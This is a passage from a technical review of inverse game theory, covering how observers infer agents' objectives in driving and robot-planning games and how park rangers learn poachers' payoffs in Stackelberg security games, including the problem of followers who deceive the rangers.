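where Qᵢ is the cost of being in state x, Rᵢ sets the cost of control and ẋ is the rate at which the state changes. The equation means that the remaining cost falls at exactly the rate at which the agent is paying it. A second equation states that the agent's control is the best one given ∇Vᵢ. The other agent's reactions don't need a separate model because they are already part of the observed ẋ.

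If Vᵢ and Qᵢ are weighted sums of known features, both equations are linear in the unknown weights, so linear regression can estimate them, with one entry of Rᵢ fixed to set the scale. Starting from a Gaussian prior, each measurement updates the mean and covariance of the weights by a short formula, and the program can then discard the measurement. As with other residual methods, the observer needs the state, its rate of change and both agents' controls.

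In a simulated game, 30 measurements covering 0.3 seconds were enough to predict one agent's controls closely. Bianchin and colleagues then drew 10,000 sets of weights from their estimate and calculated a range for the state over the next six seconds. With 99% confidence, a path drawn from the same estimate has at most a 5.31% chance of leaving this range. The guarantee applies to the program's estimate of the agent, so it would not hold for a person whose objectives the features can't represent. The prior was also favorable because its average was the center of the distribution from which the researchers drew the true costs.

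The method's limits were clearer in a second simulation, in which a person and a robot shared control. The estimated Vᵢ was accurate for states the system had visited, but uncertainty remained large elsewhere.

### Drivers who misjudge each other

All these methods assume that the agents know one another's objectives and only the observer doesn't. *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives* (Khan, Li and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) drops this assumption. In its model, each agent has an objective and a belief about everyone else's. The agent computes an equilibrium of the game it thinks it is playing, then carries out its own part. The observer estimates both the objectives and the beliefs, so N agents require N² sets of parameters instead of N.

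Suppose a driver wants to move into the next lane, but this driver and the one already there are both wrong about which lane the other wants. Each holds back for the other, so neither changes lanes. An observer who assumes that they understand each other would conclude that both want to stay where they are. Khan and colleagues prove that, in games with linear motion and quadratic costs, the error from this assumption depends on how much the games the agents think they are playing differ.

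The extra parameters also create more ambiguity. If driver 2 in the merge example believes that driver 1's weight is ŵ₁, driver 2's open-loop plan is to give 30w₂/(1 + ŵ₁ + w₂) meters. If driver 2 gives 10 meters, the weights could be w₂ = 1 and ŵ₁ = 1, or w₂ = 2 and ŵ₁ = 3. In the second case, driver 2 cares more about the gap but expects driver 1 to make most of the room.

Khan and colleagues' simulation shows the same difficulty. Early on, their program wrongly inferred that two cars were in a standoff because each believed the other was heading for the middle of the road. When one car changed lanes, the estimate of its belief about the other quickly became correct. The estimate of the other car's belief never became fully correct, because once the cars had separated, that belief no longer affected how either car drove. The search can also get stuck, since the problem isn't convex even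 with linear motion and quadratic costs.

### More agents, and real robots

*A Forward-Inverse Dynamic Game Framework for Enhanced Multi-Agent Trajectory Planning* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these ideas. A neural network takes the last second of every agent's motion, and a map if available, and returns each agent's weights on four fixed features: distance to the goal, distance to others, leaving the lane and control effort. It is trained to find weights under which the demonstrated paths score better than simulated alternatives. A planner then computes a feedback equilibrium in which agents are penalized for departing from a reference policy. The penalty is up to ten times as strong near other agents or obstacles as it is far from them, on the theory that people stick to familiar behavior when they might collide.

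The table shows the number of collisions over 50 simulated trials. In the first three columns, agents had to swap places, and in the last, five cars had to negotiate a highway merge.

| Method | 2 agents | 4 agents | 20 agents | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Others keep their current speed | 0 | 2 | 12 | 6 |
| Open-loop equilibrium (Peters and colleagues, 2021) | 0 | 6 | 15 | 3 |
| Feedback equilibrium with a fixed penalty (an earlier method, KLGame) | 0 | 3 | 7 | 2 |
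| Liu and colleagues | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

With two agents, none of these methods had a collision. With four, the feedback methods had fewer collisions than the open-loop method, but no fewer than the planner that assumed nobody would react. They did better than both only with twenty agents and in the merge. When four or twenty agents swapped places, the open-loop method had more collisions than the planner that assumed nobody would react, so planning with a game-theoretic model isn't always safer than planning without one. The average position error of Liu and colleagues' method rose from 0.13 with two agents to 18.6 with twenty.

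Some of the paper's other figures are hard to trust. It measures the error in the weights as one minus the cosine of the angle between the true and estimated weights. This can't exceed 1 when all the weights are positive, but the reported averages go up to 6.51. The text also describes 500 place-swapping trials without a collision, which doesn't fit the two collisions in 50 trials with four agents.

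The demonstrations in these trials were simulated, as in the other studies from 2025 and 2026 described here. Jain and colleagues cite some evidence from recordings of real people. In two forecasting methods from 2023, by Diehl and others and by Lidard and others, adding game-theoretic components to neural networks improved predictions. Better predictions don't show that the inferred objectives are correct, however, since a method can learn good policies but poor rewards, as MAMQL did.

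Liu and colleagues also tried their planner on two small wheeled robots sharing a room with one person, using demonstrations people had given with a joystick. The robots and the person had to swap places or cross paths without knowing one another's goals. Planning took 35 milliseconds per step on a small computer, within the 100 available. The paper shows the resulting paths but doesn't report collision rates or compare the inferred objectives with what the person wanted.

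## How can a defender learn an attacker's objectives?

Rangers can learn what poachers want by changing their patrols and seeing where the poachers go next. Researchers model this as a *security game*. A defender with too few guards to cover every target divides them among the targets at random, and an attacker who has watched the patrols picks a target. This is a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds to it. The defender's best policy depends on the attacker's payoffs. The defender can choose the situations in which the attacker has to act, which someone who only has a recording of the attacker's behavior can't do.

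### Where a poacher changes target

*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with two conservation areas. The rangers can patrol only one area at a time. The table lists the rangers' payoff first.

| | Poacher attacks area 1 | Poacher attacks area 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Rangers patrol area 1** | 1, −1 | −1, ⅓ |
| **Rangers patrol area 2** | −1, 3 | 0.99, −1 |

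If the rangers patrol area 1 with probability p, the poacher earns 3 − 4p on average there and 4p/3 − 1 in area 2. The two payoffs are equal at p = ¾, so the poacher attacks area 1 if p is lower and area 2 if p is higher.

Now suppose the rangers know that getting caught costs the poacher 1, but don't know the gains V₁ and V₂ from a successful attack. At the value of p where the poacher changes target,

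(V₁ + 1)(1 − p) = (V₂ + 1)p.

A change at p = ¾ therefore means that V₁ + 1 is three times V₂ + 1. The rangers can find this point by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. They start at p = ½, see an attack on area 1, and conclude that the point is higher. Ten such trials locate it to within 0.001.

The ratio is enough to predict which area the poacher will attack under any patrol, but not how the poacher would react to a heavier fine. With the current fine of 1 added to each gain, gains of 11 and 3 give the same ratio as the true gains of 3 and ⅓. If the fine were 2, a poacher with the true gains would change target when the more valuable area was patrolled 68% of the time, and one with gains of 11 and 3 would change at 72%.

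The rangers' best policy is very close to the point where the poacher switches targets. If they patrol area 1 74% of the time, the poacher attacks it and the rangers earn 0.48 on average. At 76%, the poacher moves to area 2 and the rangers earn −0.52. Theorists usually assume that an indifferent follower does what the leader prefers, and they call the leader's best outcome under this assumption a *strong Stackelberg equilibrium*. The rangers can get almost the same result by staying slightly below ¾.

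Real rangers would want a larger margin, because a poacher has to estimate p from experience. *Calibrated Stackelberg Games* (2023) adapts learning methods to followers who only approximately best-respond, and makes the leader's final policy robust to their errors. In this example, patrolling area 1 70% of the time would lower the rangers' average to 0.4, but a poacher who misjudged p by up to 5 percentage points would still attack area 1.

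### Attackers who never make mistakes

With more than two patrol plans, the defender has to find boundaries instead of a single point. A policy over m plans consists of m probabilities that add up to 1. For each of the attacker's n actions, the policies that make it a best response form a region with flat sides. Once the defender knows these regions, a linear program finds the best policy in each one.

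In 2009, Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala proposed a way to find the boundaries. The defender starts with two policies to which the attacker responds differently, then uses binary search along the line between them to find a point where the response changes. More searches nearby find enough points to determine the whole boundary. *The Sample Complexity of Stackelberg Games* (Bacchiocchi, Bollini and colleagues, 2024) reports that the number of trials can grow exponentially with both m and L, the number of bits needed to write down a payoff.

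Peng and others removed the exponential dependence on L in 2019. Their algorithm needs a polynomial number of trials if either m or n is fixed, and they proved that no algorithm can avoid exponential growth when both increase. A region can have very many corners, and the general upper bound on that number with ten plans and ten actions is 184,756.

Bacchiocchi and colleagues found several problems with Peng's algorithm. It assumes that an indifferent attacker breaks ties in whatever way the algorithm needs, and it can fail even when all its assumptions hold. It also draws policies at random without limiting their number of digits. As a result, repeatedly halving the search line can take about 2ᴸ trials if a boundary lies extremely close to one end. Bacchiocchi and colleagues' algorithm limits the digits and drops the assumption about ties. Using fewer digits reduces the number of trials but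 makes the algorithm less likely to finish.

Security games are easier than general Stackelberg games because a target's appeal depends only on how often the defender guards it. Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia showed in 2014 that a polynomial number of trials is enough for security games. But all these algorithms assume that each response is reliable, so one attack on the wrong target can send a search to the wrong half of the line.

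### Why mistakes help

If the poacher instead follows the logit formula with precision η = 1, the frequencies of attacks satisfy

log(q₁/q₂) = (V₁ + 1)(1 − p) − (V₂ + 1)p,

where q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities of attacking each area. When the rangers divide their time equally, the poacher attacks area 1 in 79% of cases. A poacher with gains of 11 and 3 would do so in 98%. A perfectly rational poacher would attack area 1 every time with either set of gains. Two different patrols give two equations, which determine both V₁ and V₂ if η is known.

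*Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2022) extends this argument to any Stackelberg game with known η. As in the stag hunt, if the leader has m actions, the follower's responses to m linearly independent policies are enough, however many actions the follower has.

This count assumes that the leader sees the follower's exact probabilities. If the leader sees only one action at a time, the number of observations needed to find the payoffs to within ε, with probability 1 − δ, is of order

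m log(mn/δ) / (ρε²).

Here ρ reflects how rarely the follower chooses some actions, and is typically about 1/n. With ten actions on each side, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 76,000 observations, ignoring constants. That is far fewer than exponential growth would require, but still more than most parks could collect. As in the crossing example, very bad mistakes may be too rare to measure.

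Security games need fewer patrols because each target's appeal is linear in how often the defender guards it. Each target then has two unknowns, its appeal when unguarded and the slope. Adding the same constant to every target's appeal doesn't change the attacker's choices, so n targets have 2n − 1 unknowns in total. Two patrols give 2(n − 1) equations, one too few. Haghtalab and others proved in 2016 that three sufficiently different patrols are enough.

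Knowing what the follower would do by mistake can also change the leader's best policy. Wu and colleagues give this example, again with the leader's payoff first:

| | Follower chooses 1 | Follower chooses 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader chooses 1** | 100, 0.9 | 0.9, 1 |
| **Leader chooses 2** | −99, 0.9 | 1.1, 1 |

A perfectly rational follower always chooses 2, so the leader should also choose 2 and earn 1.1. Wu and colleagues cite experiments in which people had a precision of 7.6 when payoffs ranged from 0 to 1. A follower with this precision has a 32% chance of choosing 1. Against this follower, the leader earns an average of about −31 by choosing 2 and 33 by choosing 1. Estimates of people's precision from other experiments range from 4 to 16, so a leader who assumed the wrong value could misjudge the follower's payoffs by a factor of two or more.

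### When one patrol isn't enough

Bergerault and colleagues argue that the leader doesn't need to know the follower's exact payoffs, because there is no reason to distinguish two sets of payoffs if the same patrol is best against both. They study *strategic identifiability*, which is whether the data are enough to infer a reward that leads to a good policy. They measure error by the *Stackelberg sub-optimality*, which is the leader's highest achievable payoff minus the payoff from the policy that looked best under the inferred reward. Unlike the Nash gap, this measure accounts for how the follower would respond to a new policy.

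Even this weaker goal can be impossible if the defender never changes the patrol. Suppose a defender earns 1 when an attacker goes to a decoy and 0 otherwise, and has always used each of two patrol plans half the time. One kind of attacker finds the decoy more attractive the more often the defender uses plan 1, and another finds it less attractive. With an even split, both kinds are indifferent and go to the decoy half the time, so no amount of data from this patrol can show which kind the defender faces.

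The difference matters when the defender tries to improve. With η = 1 and the payoffs that Bergerault and colleagues use, if the defender always chooses plan 1, the first kind of attacker goes to the decoy 62% of the time and the second kind 38%. A similar pair of attackers exists for every fixed patrol. When η = 1, no procedure can guarantee, with probability above one half, that the defender's payoff is within 0.077 of the best possible. But the proof uses attackers chosen to suit the patrol, so it doesn't imply that a fixed patrol is uninformative about every attacker.

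### Choosing informative patrols

Bergerault and colleagues therefore have the leader choose each policy for what it is likely to reveal about the unknown payoffs. They measure this by *Fisher information*, which is high when a small change in those payoffs would noticeably change the probabilities of what the leader observes.

Suppose the rangers already know that V₁ + 1 is three times V₂ + 1, and want to learn the size of V₁ + 1, which is really 4. With η = 1, each observed attack provides information equal to

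q₁q₂(1 − 4p/3)².

| Patrols in area 1 | Attacks on area 1 | Information per attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 0.018 |
| 30% | 92% | 0.027 |
| 50% | 79% | 0.018 |
| 75% | 50% | 0 |

At 75%, the poacher is indifferent whatever the size of the gains. At 0%, almost every attack is on area 1, so the attack frequencies are hard to distinguish from those of a poacher with somewhat larger gains. The best choice is about 30%. The rangers can't calculate it exactly without already knowing the poacher's gains, so they use their current estimate of the gains and update it after every attack.

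With several unknown weights, the information from a patrol μ is a matrix:

I(μ) = η² Cov[ψ_μ(b)],

where ψ_μ(b) lists the average features of the attacker's action b under that patrol, and the covariance uses the attacker's predicted choice probabilities. If G is the total information so far, the algorithm picks the patrol that maximizes the trace of G⁻¹I(μ). This favors patrols that reduce whatever uncertainty remains. It then estimates the weights by maximum likelihood.

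The d/√K guarantee mentioned earlier for K rounds and d features requires a warm-up phase whose length grows exponentially with η times the maximum size of the weights. In the experiments, however, the warm-up made little difference.

Bergerault and colleagues prove the matching lower bound with a game that has d patrol plans, one of which slightly raises the chance of the response the defender wants. Someone who divides K observations among d plans has only about K/d for each, which is too few to detect a small enough effect. In the worst case, the expected loss is at least

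(R_max/44)√(d/K),

where R_max is the leader's largest payoff. The paper also states an upper bound on the expected loss of order √(d/K), but the guarantee from which it derives this bound has d in place of √d. The dependence on K is therefore better established than the dependence on d.

The researchers tested the algorithm on a simulation of Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, based on recorded elephant movements. Rangers chose among 23 patrol routes, and poachers among 23 places. The poachers' reward depended on three features: the value of the animals in a place, how much of that place the patrol covered, and the product of the two. The algorithm had to learn the weight of each feature from at most 1,600 poacher actions.

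It performed about as well as or better than every alternative, including random patrols and methods that learned from a fixed equilibrium. The best fixed-equilibrium method came close on the rangers' original objective. The advantage was clearer when the rangers used the same estimates for ten other objectives, such as protecting particular parts of the park. The advantage over random choices grew with the number of actions in an artificial game where only one of the leader's actions revealed anything. The simulated poachers followed the logit formula with the correct features and precision, so these tests don't show how the method would perform against real poachers.

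### The cost of exploring

Patrols chosen to learn an attacker's objectives may protect animals poorly. In the two-area example with η = 1, the rangers' average payoff is −0.33 when they patrol area 1 in 30% of cases, and 0.08 when they patrol it in about 63% of cases, which is the best rate.

Chen, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality*, include this cost. In each round, the leader minimizes

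(expected cost under the current estimate) − ρₜ × (Fisher information).

The weight ρₜ falls to zero over time, so the leader explores at first and later concentrates on its own cost. In one version, ρₜ also drops almost to zero once the estimates stop changing much.

Chen and colleagues prove that the estimates approach the true parameters and that, when costs are quadratic, the leader's action approaches the Stackelberg equilibrium. Unlike Bergerault and colleagues, they don't say how many rounds this takes. They also assume that every leader action, repeated often enough, would reveal the follower's parameters, which rules out the problem with the decoy.

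The assumption holds in the quadratic example because the follower's responses are normally distributed, with a spread that depends on the unknown parameters but not on the leader's action. Someone who knew the precision could therefore learn the parameters just from how much the responses vary. In 300 simulated games of 100 rounds, exploring brought the leader closer to the equilibrium early on, but a leader who never explored caught up. With the decoy, a leader who kept to the same patrol would never catch up.

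### Do real attackers behave like this?

People don't necessarily weigh gains and risks by their average payoff. In 2013, Nguyen, Yang and colleagues proposed a variant of the logit model, *subjective utility quantal response* (SUQR), in which the appeal of target i is

w₁xᵢ + w₂Rᵢ + w₃Pᵢ.

Here xᵢ is the probability that the defender guards target i, Rᵢ is the attacker's reward for success, and Pᵢ is the penalty for failure. The average payoff would be (1 − xᵢ)Rᵢ + xᵢPᵢ. The separate weights allow for people who, for example, care more about the risk of getting caught than about the size of the reward. Appeal is still linear in xᵢ, so the result about three patrols applies to SUQR too.

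The researchers tested the model with 547 people who played more than 11,000 games as attackers. A defender who planned for SUQR did significantly better than one who used MATCH, a method that guards against attackers' mistakes without modeling them. Experts in security intelligence behaved more rationally than people recruited online, but a defender still did better against the experts by planning for SUQR than by assuming they were perfectly rational. Because the researchers set the payoffs, the results are evidence about how people choose, but they don't show that an analyst could recover unknown payoffs from those choices.

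Repeated games are a harder test because people learn from what happens to them. In 2015, Kar, Fang and colleagues described experiments in which the same people played against a defender over several weeks. Participants adapted according to whether their earlier attacks had succeeded, which SUQR doesn't represent. The early estimates were unreliable because participants had seen too few combinations of risk and reward, not because there was too little data. Their choices were therefore little evidence of how they would react to other combinations. A fixed patrol causes the same problem. The researchers' model, SHARP, accounts for past successes and failures and for people's distorted perception of probabilities.

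Poaching records from Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda provide evidence from outside the laboratory, but rangers find only some of the snares. A place with no recorded poaching may be safe or just rarely patrolled. CAPTURE, which Nguyen, Sinha and colleagues introduced in 2016, accounts for this by combining a behavioral model of where poachers attack with a model of whether rangers detect the attack.

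In 2017, Kar, Ford and colleagues compared 41 models on two years of data from the park. Their system, INTERCEPT, outperformed CAPTURE and similar models. It is a collection of decision trees that predicts attacks from features of each place without estimating any payoffs. In a one-month field test, rangers who followed its predictions found a poached elephant and more than a dozen snares, including a roll of elephant snares that the poachers had not yet set.

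The same year, Gholami, Ford and colleagues reported a five-month controlled test of a successor that combined classifiers with a model of how poaching spreads over space and time. Rangers patrolled more than 450 square kilometers without knowing the predicted risk levels, and they found more snares and snared animals in the areas predicted to be high risk than in those predicted to be low risk.

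These results favor classifiers for forecasting poaching under patrols similar to past ones. They are weaker evidence about how poachers would respond to a very different patrol policy, where knowing their payoffs should help most. The field tests checked where poaching occurred but did not compare the two approaches after a deliberate policy change.

### Attackers who imitate someone else

An attacker who knows the defender is learning may deliberately mislead the defender. In Gan and colleagues' example, the poacher's gains change with black-market prices. A type A poacher has the payoffs in the first table, while a type B poacher gains 1 from a successful attack in either area. The rangers could tell the two types apart by patrolling area 1 60% of the time, because type A would then attack area 1 and type B would attack area 2.

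But a type A poacher does better by acting like type B. The rangers then divide their time equally, which is their best policy against type B. The poacher attacks area 1 and earns 1 on average instead of 0, and the rangers earn 0 instead of ½. In another of Gan and colleagues' examples, a leader who ignores deception can lose almost all of its payoff. Deception can also help both players. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a follower who pretends to like cooperation can persuade the leader to cooperate, and both get −1 instead of −2.

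*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan et al., 2020) proves that a follower that can fake any payoffs can make the leader settle on any outcome that gives the leader at least its *maximin* payoff, the most the leader can guarantee without knowing anything about the follower. The follower pretends to have payoffs under which it would respond harmfully to any policy more favorable to the leader. It can compute suitable false payoffs in polynomial time, and can make the desired outcome the only equilibrium by giving up an arbitrarily small amount of its own payoff.

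The rangers' maximin payoff is about −0.0025, which they can guarantee by spending 49.9% of patrols on area 1. The best lie would give a type A poacher a payoff of 1.005, barely more than imitating type B would. Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019) find in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* that manipulation in security games normally leads the defender to a maximin policy, which the defender could have calculated without observing the attacker.

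One defense is to announce in advance how the patrol will depend on what the rangers learn. In Gan and colleagues' example, a poacher who acts like type A faces patrols in area 1 three quarters of the time. A poacher who acts like type B faces patrols there slightly more than half the time, so a real type B poacher attacks area 2. A type A poacher pretending to be type B would also have to attack area 2 and would lose ⅓ on average, which is worse than the 0 from behaving truthfully.

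This lowers the rangers' payoff by only 0.005 when the poacher really is type B. If both types are equally likely, the rangers' average payoff is about 0.25, compared with 0 if they ignore deception or use the best single patrol for both types. The defense depends on the rangers noticing when a supposed type B poacher attacks the wrong area.

Finding or even approximating the best such plan is NP-hard in general. The problem becomes tractable if the leader may choose at random among policies for each type and must give every follower a reason to be truthful. For security games, Gan, Guo and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm and a heuristic for when the defender doesn't know which payoffs are possible. Both methods significantly improved the defender's payoff in their experiments.

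Another defense is to react slowly. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (2022) studies followers who accept a loss now to mislead the leader. If followers discount later rounds, delaying the leader's response reduces what they gain from lying. A type A poacher who acts like type B at the 60% test patrol loses 0.8 once and later gains 1 per round. With a discount factor of 0.9, the poacher no longer benefits from lying if the rangers wait 24 rounds before using what they saw. With 0.99, the rangers would have to wait about 480 rounds, and would be using a worse patrol in the meantime.

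All these models have a single follower. If a park has many independent poachers, one who attacks a less profitable area to mislead the rangers bears the whole loss but shares the benefit with the others. Deception is therefore a more serious concern when the attacker is one organized group.
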